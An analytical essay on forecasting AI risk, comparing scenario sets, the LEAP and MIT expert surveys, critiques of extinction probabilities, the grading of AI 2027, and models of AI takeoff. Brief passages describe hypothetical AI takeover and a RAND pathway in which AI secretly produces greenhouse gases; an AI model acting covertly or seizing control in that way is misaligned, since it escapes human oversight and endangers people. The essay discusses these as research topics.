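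The two sets also cover different ranges. The lowest UK capability score still describes AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026, so no UK scenario corresponds to Progress Stalls. Some of this difference comes from timing. The OECD team used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, leading models could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited by the Government Office for Science. If progress stopped today, it would stop at a higher level than the OECD team described.

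Scenarios with similar names can also describe different outcomes. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at physical as well as cognitive tasks, whereas robots still lag in the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario. A forecaster with a single view of AI progress could therefore reasonably think the OECD's scenario is much more likely by 2030 than LEAP's.

Scenario writing depends heavily on judgement, and a second team working from the same evidence would probably produce a different set. The Centre for Future Generations combined structured foresight methods with expert judgement to write its scenarios, and it explicitly doesn't claim to offer a universally replicable method. This matters less for a comparison than it may seem, because the forecasters need a common set of scenarios rather than a uniquely correct one.

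### LEAP's ninth survey

LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), regularly surveys experts such as computer scientists and economists. It also surveys members of the US public and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The panel began with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers reweight to represent the country. The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 9 from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Wave 9 summary gives medians but not the number of people who answered each question, so readers can't calculate margins of error from it.

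The survey asked for several forecasts twice, once for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and once for a world in which it is rapid. The experts' medians were:

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk to 2100 | about 30% | 67% |
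| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Same, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

As before, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. To calculate AI's share of the risk, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median. In the rapid world, the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%.

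These figures suggest that experts expect faster AI progress to increase the risk from AI but leave other risks about the same. In the rapid world, the total risk is 15% and AI accounts for 10 percentage points, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow world, the AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, so the total is near 7% and other risks again come to about 5%. This arithmetic is rough, since medians from different questions needn't fit together. The result is still somewhat surprising, because rapid progress could plausibly reduce other risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development, or raise them by making wars more likely. Perhaps experts expect these effects to cancel out, or perhaps few of them thought about the non-AI risks separately in each scenario.

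The panel disagreed about what counts as an AI risk. Respondents who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as largely independent of it. If AI helped to start a nuclear war that would probably have happened anyway, the two groups could attribute the same deaths to different causes. Better data on AI capabilities wouldn't settle that disagreement.

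Other questions covered less extreme outcomes. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without any condition on AI progress, the experts expected the number of authoritarian countries among those ten economies to stay about the same.

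Both experts and superforecasters in the survey also gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the US directive of June 12 on foreign access to two Anthropic models as such a restriction, because those models were already public.

*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel in 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with the rest going to a moderate scenario. Readers objected that the survey had instead asked what share of panellists would eventually say that the world most closely matched each scenario. The institute then changed the wording in its full report. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still have answered 23% for the rapid scenario because they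 expected colleagues to interpret the same evidence differently.

Suppose the percentages were probabilities anyway. Rapid progress would then contribute 0.23 × 1% = 0.23 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2030, out of LEAP's overall figure of 0.3%. More than three quarters of the near-term risk would come from a scenario the experts thought fairly unlikely. An error in the weight of the rapid scenario would therefore matter far more than an error in the slow-world forecast, and LEAP measured the weights indirectly.

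LEAP has also surveyed the economic effects of AI. Here too, it helps to separate how fast AI will progress from how that progress would affect economic growth, productivity, employment and inequality. Two economists who agree about the effects can still publish very different growth forecasts if they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### The MIT study

Saeri and colleagues instead used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each of the 24 risks was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, once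 assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigation.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and concentration of power at 18%. With pragmatic mitigation, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The 95% interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

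These risks shouldn't be added together or treated as independent, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that AI help with a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But if every catastrophe counted under dangerous capabilities and some also counted elsewhere, the overall chance would be only 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask for the overall chance, so their results are compatible with anything from 21.5% to near certainty.

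Beyond the headline definitions of catastrophe, details of the questions make the MIT and LEAP figures even harder to compare. On the MIT scale, severe financial losses end at 10 billion dollars and catastrophic ones begin at 100 billion, so a loss of 50 billion fits neither level. Both of LEAP's medians for cybercrime losses in 2031 fall in this gap. The MIT researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. The MIT question also covers harm over five years, while LEAP's question about 100 billion dollars in damage concerns an event. An expert could therefore reach the MIT threshold by adding up five years of AI-enabled fraud, without imagining any single disaster.

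The MIT rubric covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, and experts rating the same risk may have had different kinds in mind. Saeri and colleagues concede that the rubric's levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The dates and conditions also differ. The MIT study varied policy, while LEAP varied the pace of AI progress. A LEAP respondent may therefore assume that governments will react to rapid progress, but an MIT respondent working under business as usual is supposed to exclude such a reaction.

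No adjustment to the published averages can remove all these differences. The MIT data are public, so anyone can calculate medians to match LEAP's, but that would remove only the least important difference. A much better test would be to put both questions to one panel. If the same people answered about 20% to the MIT question and about 0.3% to LEAP's, the definitions would explain the gap. If they gave similar answers to both, the gap would come mostly from who was asked.

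### What a contrast between scenarios can attribute

The Forecasting Research Institute rightly says only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid AI progress. Comparing scenarios within one panel keeps the forecasters and definitions the same, and it shows which outcomes depend most on the pace of AI progress. The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but projected cybercrime losses in 2031 are only about 50% higher.

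But the rapid scenario changes compute, data, algorithms and adoption together, so the contrast between scenarios cannot separate their effects. Two experts might both expect 24 billion dollars more in cybercrime losses under rapid progress, one because stronger models will find more software vulnerabilities, the other because criminals will mostly use existing voice-cloning tools on a larger scale. Their answers would be identical, but limits on training compute would address only the first expert's concern.

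The contrast also does not measure the total harm due to AI, because LEAP's slow scenario includes AI too. Experts still expect cybercrime losses in that scenario to more than double between 2025 and 2031, and the increase may come partly from AI and partly from unrelated causes. Measuring uplift would require a scenario without AI, or at least one in which criminals stopped adopting it.

Even the effect of pace as a whole is uncertain, since a conditional forecast is different from a causal effect. Write $do(\text{rapid})$ for a world in which something from outside makes progress rapid and leaves its other causes and circumstances as they were. In general,

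$$P(H\mid\text{rapid})-P(H\mid\text{slow})\neq P(H\mid do(\text{rapid}))-P(H\mid do(\text{slow})).$$

The left side also includes whatever else people would infer about the world if they learned that progress had been rapid.

LEAP's figures seem to contain an example. The experts expected reported cybercrime losses for 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. They answered in May and June 2026, when much of that year's crime had already happened. Progress after 2026 cannot cause losses in 2026, and progress in the remaining half of the year could cause only some of the difference. More likely, the experts treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already more useful to criminals than they had thought.

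Regulation could produce a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks that strict and lax regulation are equally likely, and that rapid progress has a 75% chance under lax regulation and a 25% chance under strict regulation. The forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe by 2050 are:

| | Strict regulation | Lax regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Rapid progress | 2% | 6% |

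If progress is rapid, regulation is probably lax, so the conditional forecast is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6% = 5%. If progress is slow, it is 0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 2.5% = 1%. These forecasts match LEAP's medians and differ by four percentage points. But with regulation held fixed, rapid progress adds 1.5 points under strict rules and 3.5 under lax ones, or 2.5 on average. The other 1.5 points arise because regulation is more likely to be lax when progress is rapid.

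The bias can also go the other way. A serious AI accident in 2028 might lead governments to restrict AI and slow its progress. The slow scenario would then include some worlds where a disaster caused the slowdown, which would raise the scenario's projected harm and make the effect of rapid progress look smaller than it is.

The scenarios describe progress only up to 2030, which further complicates the long-range forecasts. AI could advance slowly until then and very quickly afterwards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert dated human-level AI to 2050, provided that it arrives this century. Many of LEAP's slow worlds therefore probably contain extremely capable AI long before 2100. This may be why the ratio between the scenarios falls from more than twelve in 2030 to five by 2050. By then, the scenarios differ largely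 in how early powerful AI arrives.

Narrower conditions would make contrasts more informative. In a survey on AI-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about thirteen scenarios, each describing particular capabilities of language models. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if models had certain capabilities. That fivefold increase is tied to specific abilities rather than to rapid AI progress in general. However, the condition doesn't specify whether compute, data or better algorithms produced the abilities, or how many people could use them.

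The MIT study's contrast is closer to a causal one because experts estimated what would happen if governments and companies acted. In their estimates, pragmatic mitigation reduced the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 44% and from competition between developers by 58%, in relative terms. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Each reduction is an average across many unstated sets of policies, so a government can't tell from it which measure to adopt.

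A survey aimed at attribution could describe interventions directly. It could, for example, ask forecasters to suppose that an earthquake halves the world's production of AI chips in 2027, with policy and public attitudes otherwise as they expect. An earthquake gives little information about regulation or investors' confidence, so the answers would come closer to the effect of compute. Four scenarios, like those of the COVID-19 hub, could combine high and low compute with high and low adoption. These questions would be harder to answer, and some of the combinations would be strange, but forecasters would have to distinguish the drivers that LEAP's current scenarios combine.

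### When forecasters keep disagreeing

Common scenarios help only if differences in assumptions cause a good part of the disagreement. An older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), suggests that much of the disagreement about the most extreme risks has other causes. In spring 2023, researchers brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

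The participants worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither side moved substantially towards the other, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. So even if both groups had agreed on what AI would look like in 2030, most of their disagreement about 2100 would probably have remained. The study is small and predates several years of rapid progress, but it is a reason not to expect too much from scenarios that end in 2030.

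The definition of the outcome also mattered. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. One critic objected that an AI takeover could leave a booming economy and many survivors, so the definition covered only about a quarter of what he feared. When the researchers asked about a broader set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups gave much closer estimates, 40% and 30%.

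With views this far apart, the pooled number depends heavily on how the organiser combines them. Suppose that 11 people answer 20% and 11 answer 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/N}.$$

For the same 22 answers this gives 1.7%, about a sixth of the ordinary average, and nobody in the group believes either number. A panel with twice as many sceptics would produce a lower figure by both methods, even though no one had learned anything new about AI. When people divide into two camps on a question, an organiser should publish all the answers and say who belongs to which camp.

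## The case against relying on the projections, and their record so far

A government that wanted to act on the adversarial collaboration would have to choose between 20% and 0.12%, or pick a way to average them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they consider the newer estimates of extinction risk no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If people lose access to openly released AI models because of a 10% estimate, they can fairly ask how it was made.

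### What would justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. One is to count outcomes in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the answer by about 20%. Similar cases are harder to find for a country leaving the eurozone, but analysts can still look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main things a forecaster would need to know.

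A forecast can rest on a tested theory when there are no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs roughly as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

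Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only appeal to a good record of judgement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that the superforecasters' skill at geopolitical questions carries over to forecasting extinction by AI.

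Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't reveal exaggerated forecasts of rare events. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below $\epsilon = 1\%$. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, so F's average advantage is of order $\epsilon^2$, which luck easily hides. They calculate that F would need on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ forecasts, or 100 million, to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion.

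That calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about $11/\epsilon^2$ questions, or 110,000, are enough with the logarithmic score. If every question also concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. A forecasting institute could conceivably run a test of that size, so exaggeration of rare risks could be detected, though with considerable effort. The test would still measure skill only at the kinds of rare event it contained, such as bank failures or dam collapses. Applying the result to extinction by AI would require arguing that it resembles those events, which is the reference class problem again.

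Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be a reasonable rule for policy, but without those reasons their essay can't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low.

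Their argument about the logarithmic score is weaker. They think it pushes uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% scores best, on average, by reporting the mean of about 1%, which is also the right number for this person to use in a decision.

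The case against relying on projections is weaker for less extreme outcomes. Losses from cybercrime and fraud, for example, are recorded every year. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, economic effects and military spending on AI, and Narayanan advises LEAP. But they warn that a forecast can be accurate without being important. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

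### Pathways, plans and rankings

In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two writers also object to headline probabilities. They have spent much of their careers examining claims of environmental collapse, and they disclaim any special knowledge of AI. They want analysts to study how each pathway to disaster would unfold, examine the assumptions and mathematics behind it, and stop using extinction as the standard.

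Their example is a 2025 study from RAND, a policy research organisation. By their account, it ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few usable warheads exist, though such a war might kill billions. It also judged extinction through geoengineering plausible, because AI might secretly produce potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. They ask why an AI that could take over so much industry couldn't make more warheads. Readers can find a weakness like this only when a study describes its pathways rather than giving just a figure such as 5%.

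Using pathways also has a drawback, because nobody can list them all. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Relying on the essay's prediction that new risks will mostly resemble old ones would make this problem worse if AI creates an unprecedented danger.

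Sarma and colleagues, whose review RAND also published, would keep the forecasts but use them to structure planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether a scenario is plausible, would have serious consequences and would require preparation. Agencies could plan for AI scenarios in the same way and decide in advance which developments would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

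This works best for cheap measures. A safeguard is worth its cost $c$ if

$$c < p\,r\,L,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe, $r$ is the fraction of that risk the safeguard removes, and $L$ is the loss. Suppose that the loss would be a trillion dollars and that each of two safeguards would remove a tenth of the risk. A contingency plan costing 10 million dollars is worthwhile if $p$ exceeds 0.01%, while a restriction costing 5 billion dollars is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds 5%. Officials whose estimates run from 0.1% to 10% could all support the plan but would split over the restriction. Planners also need at least a rough probability to decide what counts as plausible, or they would have to prepare for alien invasions.

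Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they mainly oppose restrictions on AI development. But they also claim that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in a comment under their essay that uncertainty counts against both sides, which seems right. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it.

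Ranking safeguards may avoid part of the dispute. As the comparison of bank-transfer delays with limits on voice cloning showed, two models' damage estimates can differ tenfold while both models rank the same measure higher. Jackson and colleagues add that a directional estimate may be enough to choose between safeguards, whereas enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious upper estimates. But nobody has validated the rankings either. If two models both underestimated how much fraud depends on cloned voices, both would rank the wrong measure higher.

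### How AI 2027 has fared

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against events, unlike arguments about extinction, which can't be settled by waiting for the outcome. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events. Both work on the project, so they were grading their own group's predictions.

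In February 2026 they found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. In July they said newer data put the pace at "more like 75%".

Individual results vary widely around the average. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the 18 billion predicted. The length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the group's originally published curve, which contained an error. A strict grader would probably use the published curve.

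The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, so the AI Futures Project averaged results within each category before averaging the categories, which gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group chose the method that made its scenario look worse, so self-interest doesn't explain the choice. Simply stretching the scenario's calendar would put superintelligence in mid-2028 at 84% of the pace, but around the end of 2029 at 58%.

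By August the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. But the group had by then dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and the leading American company has better security than the group thinks Anthropic or OpenAI has.

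Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on pace, though they admitted that one was easy because it was already true when they published it. The grading doesn't cover the takeoff to superintelligence or any disaster that might follow. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader pointed out that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended.

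Other scorecards are harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the following year, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. The predictions had no stated probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a 48% hit rate reflects poor judgement or daring predictions. In a 2026 scorecard, an outside grader assessed eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. The grader found three on track, one clearly wrong (that openly released models would fade) and four still open or too early to grade.

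### Forecasters and benchmarks

Surveys give a broader record than a single scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 forecasters with what happened by the end of 2025. Epoch AI wrote it with the AI Futures Project and with AI Digest, which organised the survey.

| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
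| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, later updated to 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 4.7 billion dollars | 16 billion | 30.4 billion |
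| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, though they missed Cybench by a wide margin. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. The revenue question included an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have closed only part of the gap.

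The forecasters were far from representative of experts. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later predicted benchmark results about as accurately, so the forecasters' record gives little reason to prefer either group's longer-term view.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its more mixed LEAP panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions, since events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* projected and faster than the median LEAP expert expected. The institute's finding concerns capabilities and doesn't show that LEAP's risk figures are too low. To calculate the added risk, someone who now thinks rapid progress is more likely would still need LEAP's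 estimates of how dangerous such progress would be, and benchmarks can't test those estimates.

### Why capability forecasts don't validate harm forecasts

Benchmark results can show how well a forecaster judges the probability of each scenario, $P(s)$ in the formula given earlier, but not how well they judge the probability of harm within it, $P(H\mid s)$. Suppose two forecasters both give rapid progress a 50% chance and see no risk of catastrophe without it. One puts the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress at 10%, and the other at 0.1%. Their overall estimates are 5% and 0.05%, but they would give the same answer to every question about capability and earn the same score.

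The survey included a few questions closer to harm. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% for the same change in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

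Three questions are far too few to judge any forecaster, and events with a 30% chance should happen almost a third of the time. OpenAI assigns the ratings itself, and they describe what a model could help someone do. A fourth question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. But Epoch AI notes that the low forecast for biological risk is consistent with another study, in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI would help.

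Jackson and colleagues point out that only outcomes can show that a model of catastrophe is accurate, yet the model's purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes. If a warning leads a government to prevent a disaster, the forecast may look like a false alarm.

### Partial tests

Modellers can still test a harm model on smaller losses. They could, for example, fit it to data up to 2023 and see how well it predicts fraud in 2024 and 2025. They would need to separate errors in the model from errors in its assumptions about the world, as the COVID-19 hub's evaluation did. Poor records of damage and of AI's role in it limit these tests.

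Extrapolating from small losses to catastrophic ones, as scientists do with asteroids, is less reliable for AI because attackers adapt to defences. Suppose that AI-enabled cyberattacks costing over 100 million dollars happen ten times a year, and that the frequency of attacks costing more than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. Attacks costing over 100 billion dollars would then happen about once a century if $\alpha=1$ and once in 3,200 years if $\alpha=1.5$. One year of data couldn't reliably distinguish these values. Five years might, but attackers, AI systems and defences would all have changed in the meantime.

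The FBI's total for cybercrime losses in 2026 will also test LEAP's projections of 25 billion dollars under slow progress and 31 billion under rapid progress. A total of 15 billion would count against both figures, while 31 billion would support the panel's estimate of the scale of losses but would not show that AI caused the increase.

Even questions about the present can be hard to resolve when companies hold the evidence. As Mother Jones reported in November 2026, METR found that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models.

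Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing parts of a model with randomised trials. Researchers already measure how much better novice hackers perform with access to an AI system, and modellers could compare the result with their own estimate before adding it to the model. This can validate how the model treats one step of an attack, but it won't show how many people would attempt the attack or how much damage it would do.

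When no outcome data exist, sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions a result depends on. The analyst varies each input over its plausible range and records how far the output moves. An error in one input can make the whole estimate wrong, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, which starts from the computation in a human brain. According to a retrospective quoted by another reader of the *AI 2027* grading, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. Cotra had named algorithmic progress as the input she was least sure of.

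An error in an input matters less if the output barely changes when that input varies widely. Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the estimates. A model that passes both checks is more trustworthy, but it can still be badly wrong, because varying the inputs won't reveal a route to disaster that the modeller left out.

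## Whether models of AI progress disagree over inputs or structure

When two models give different dates for advanced AI, it matters whether the difference comes from their inputs or their structure. The inputs are the starting values and growth rates that a user can change, and the structure is the set of equations that turns them into a date. Anyone could have corrected the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model and run it again, but better data would not have helped much if the equations had been wrong.

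Three models show how hard it is to tell whether disagreements come from inputs or structure. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take over human work, published a takeoff model in 2023. Epoch AI described its model in *GATE* (2025). The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the one behind *AI 2027*. All three project AI capability or economic output, not harm.

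### What the models contain

Each model combines training compute $K$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$ into a single quantity, effective compute:

$$E=K\,A.$$

A training run with three times the operations and one with three times the efficiency count as the same improvement. Research raises $A$, and a simplified version of the rule is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $\dot A/A$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $R$ is research effort, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and $k$ is a constant. With human researchers alone, progress slows unless $R$ keeps growing. But if AI systems do the research and $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate becomes $kA^{\lambda-\beta}$, and progress accelerates whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

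In Davidson's model, AI can do a share $x$ of cognitive work once a training run reaches the threshold $E_x$ and there is enough compute to run the resulting system. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive work would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with the algorithms of the time, and that the easiest 20% would take a ten-thousandth of that. The model assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the tasks that remain. When AI can do 6% of the work, investors notice and spending on AI grows faster. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by about 2040.

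GATE has a more detailed economy. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Output is

$$Q=F(L,M,N),$$

where $L$ is the combined labour of people and AI, $M$ is capital such as machines and buildings, and $N$ is anything that nobody can produce more of, such as land. An imaginary planner divides $Q$ between consumption, investment in AI and other investment, and chooses the path that makes the present value of consumption as large as possible. More automation raises output, which pays for more chips and research. Adjustment costs limit how fast the planner can build. With GATE's median parameters, human-level AI arrives in 2034.

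The AI Futures Model concentrates on research inside a leading AI company. In outline, research effort is

$$R=\tau\,G(W,X),$$

where $W$ is coding work by people and AI, $X$ is the compute available for experiments, and $\tau$ is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The first milestone is the automated coder. At that point a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher, which does the same to the company's human researchers. The model's first forecasts for the automated coder had medians of late 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Eli Lifland.

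| | Davidson's takeoff model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Compute needed for full automation; gap between 20% and 100%; growth in hardware and software | Compute needed for full automation; returns to research; adjustment costs; how well AI substitutes for people | Trends in coding ability; forecasts of compute and staff; research taste |
| Central rule | $E\ge E_x$ automates a share $x$ of tasks | $Q=F(L,M,N)$, with investment chosen by a planner | $R=\tau\,G(W,X)$ |
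| Feedback loops | AI does research; investors react at 6% automation | AI raises output, which pays for more AI | AI does coding, then directs research |
| Full automation | All cognitive work that people did in 2022 | A fixed set of labour tasks | Separate milestones for coding, AI research and all cognitive work |
| Output | Dates and speed of automation | Growth, investment and automation over time | Dates of milestones and speed of AI research |
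| Headline result | All cognitive work by about 2040 | Human-level AI in 2034 with median parameters | Automated coder in late 2029 or early 2032 (first medians) |

The dates in the last row refer to different milestones. Kokotajlo's first median and Davidson's date are compatible, because the automated coder could arrive in 2029 and the automation of every kind of cognitive work could still take until 2040.

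### How the structures differ

The models combine research labour and compute differently. In the AI Futures Model, a company with unlimited coding ability still has to wait for its experiments to run. Suppose, to take a simple formula, that

$$G=\frac{2}{1/W+1/X},$$

with $W$ and $X$ both starting at 1. Ten times as much coding work raises $G$ from 1 to only 1.8, and no amount of coding can raise it above 2. If coding and compute could replace each other freely, so that $G=(W+X)/2$, the same tenfold increase would raise it to 5.5. Better research taste has no such ceiling in the formula, which is why the builders of the AI Futures Model treat taste as the likeliest source of a very fast takeoff.

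Davidson's model also gives experiments their own share of compute. GATE doesn't, according to a reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published. The reviewer thought AI companies were using more compute for research than for either training or useful inference. If so, the omission could matter a lot.
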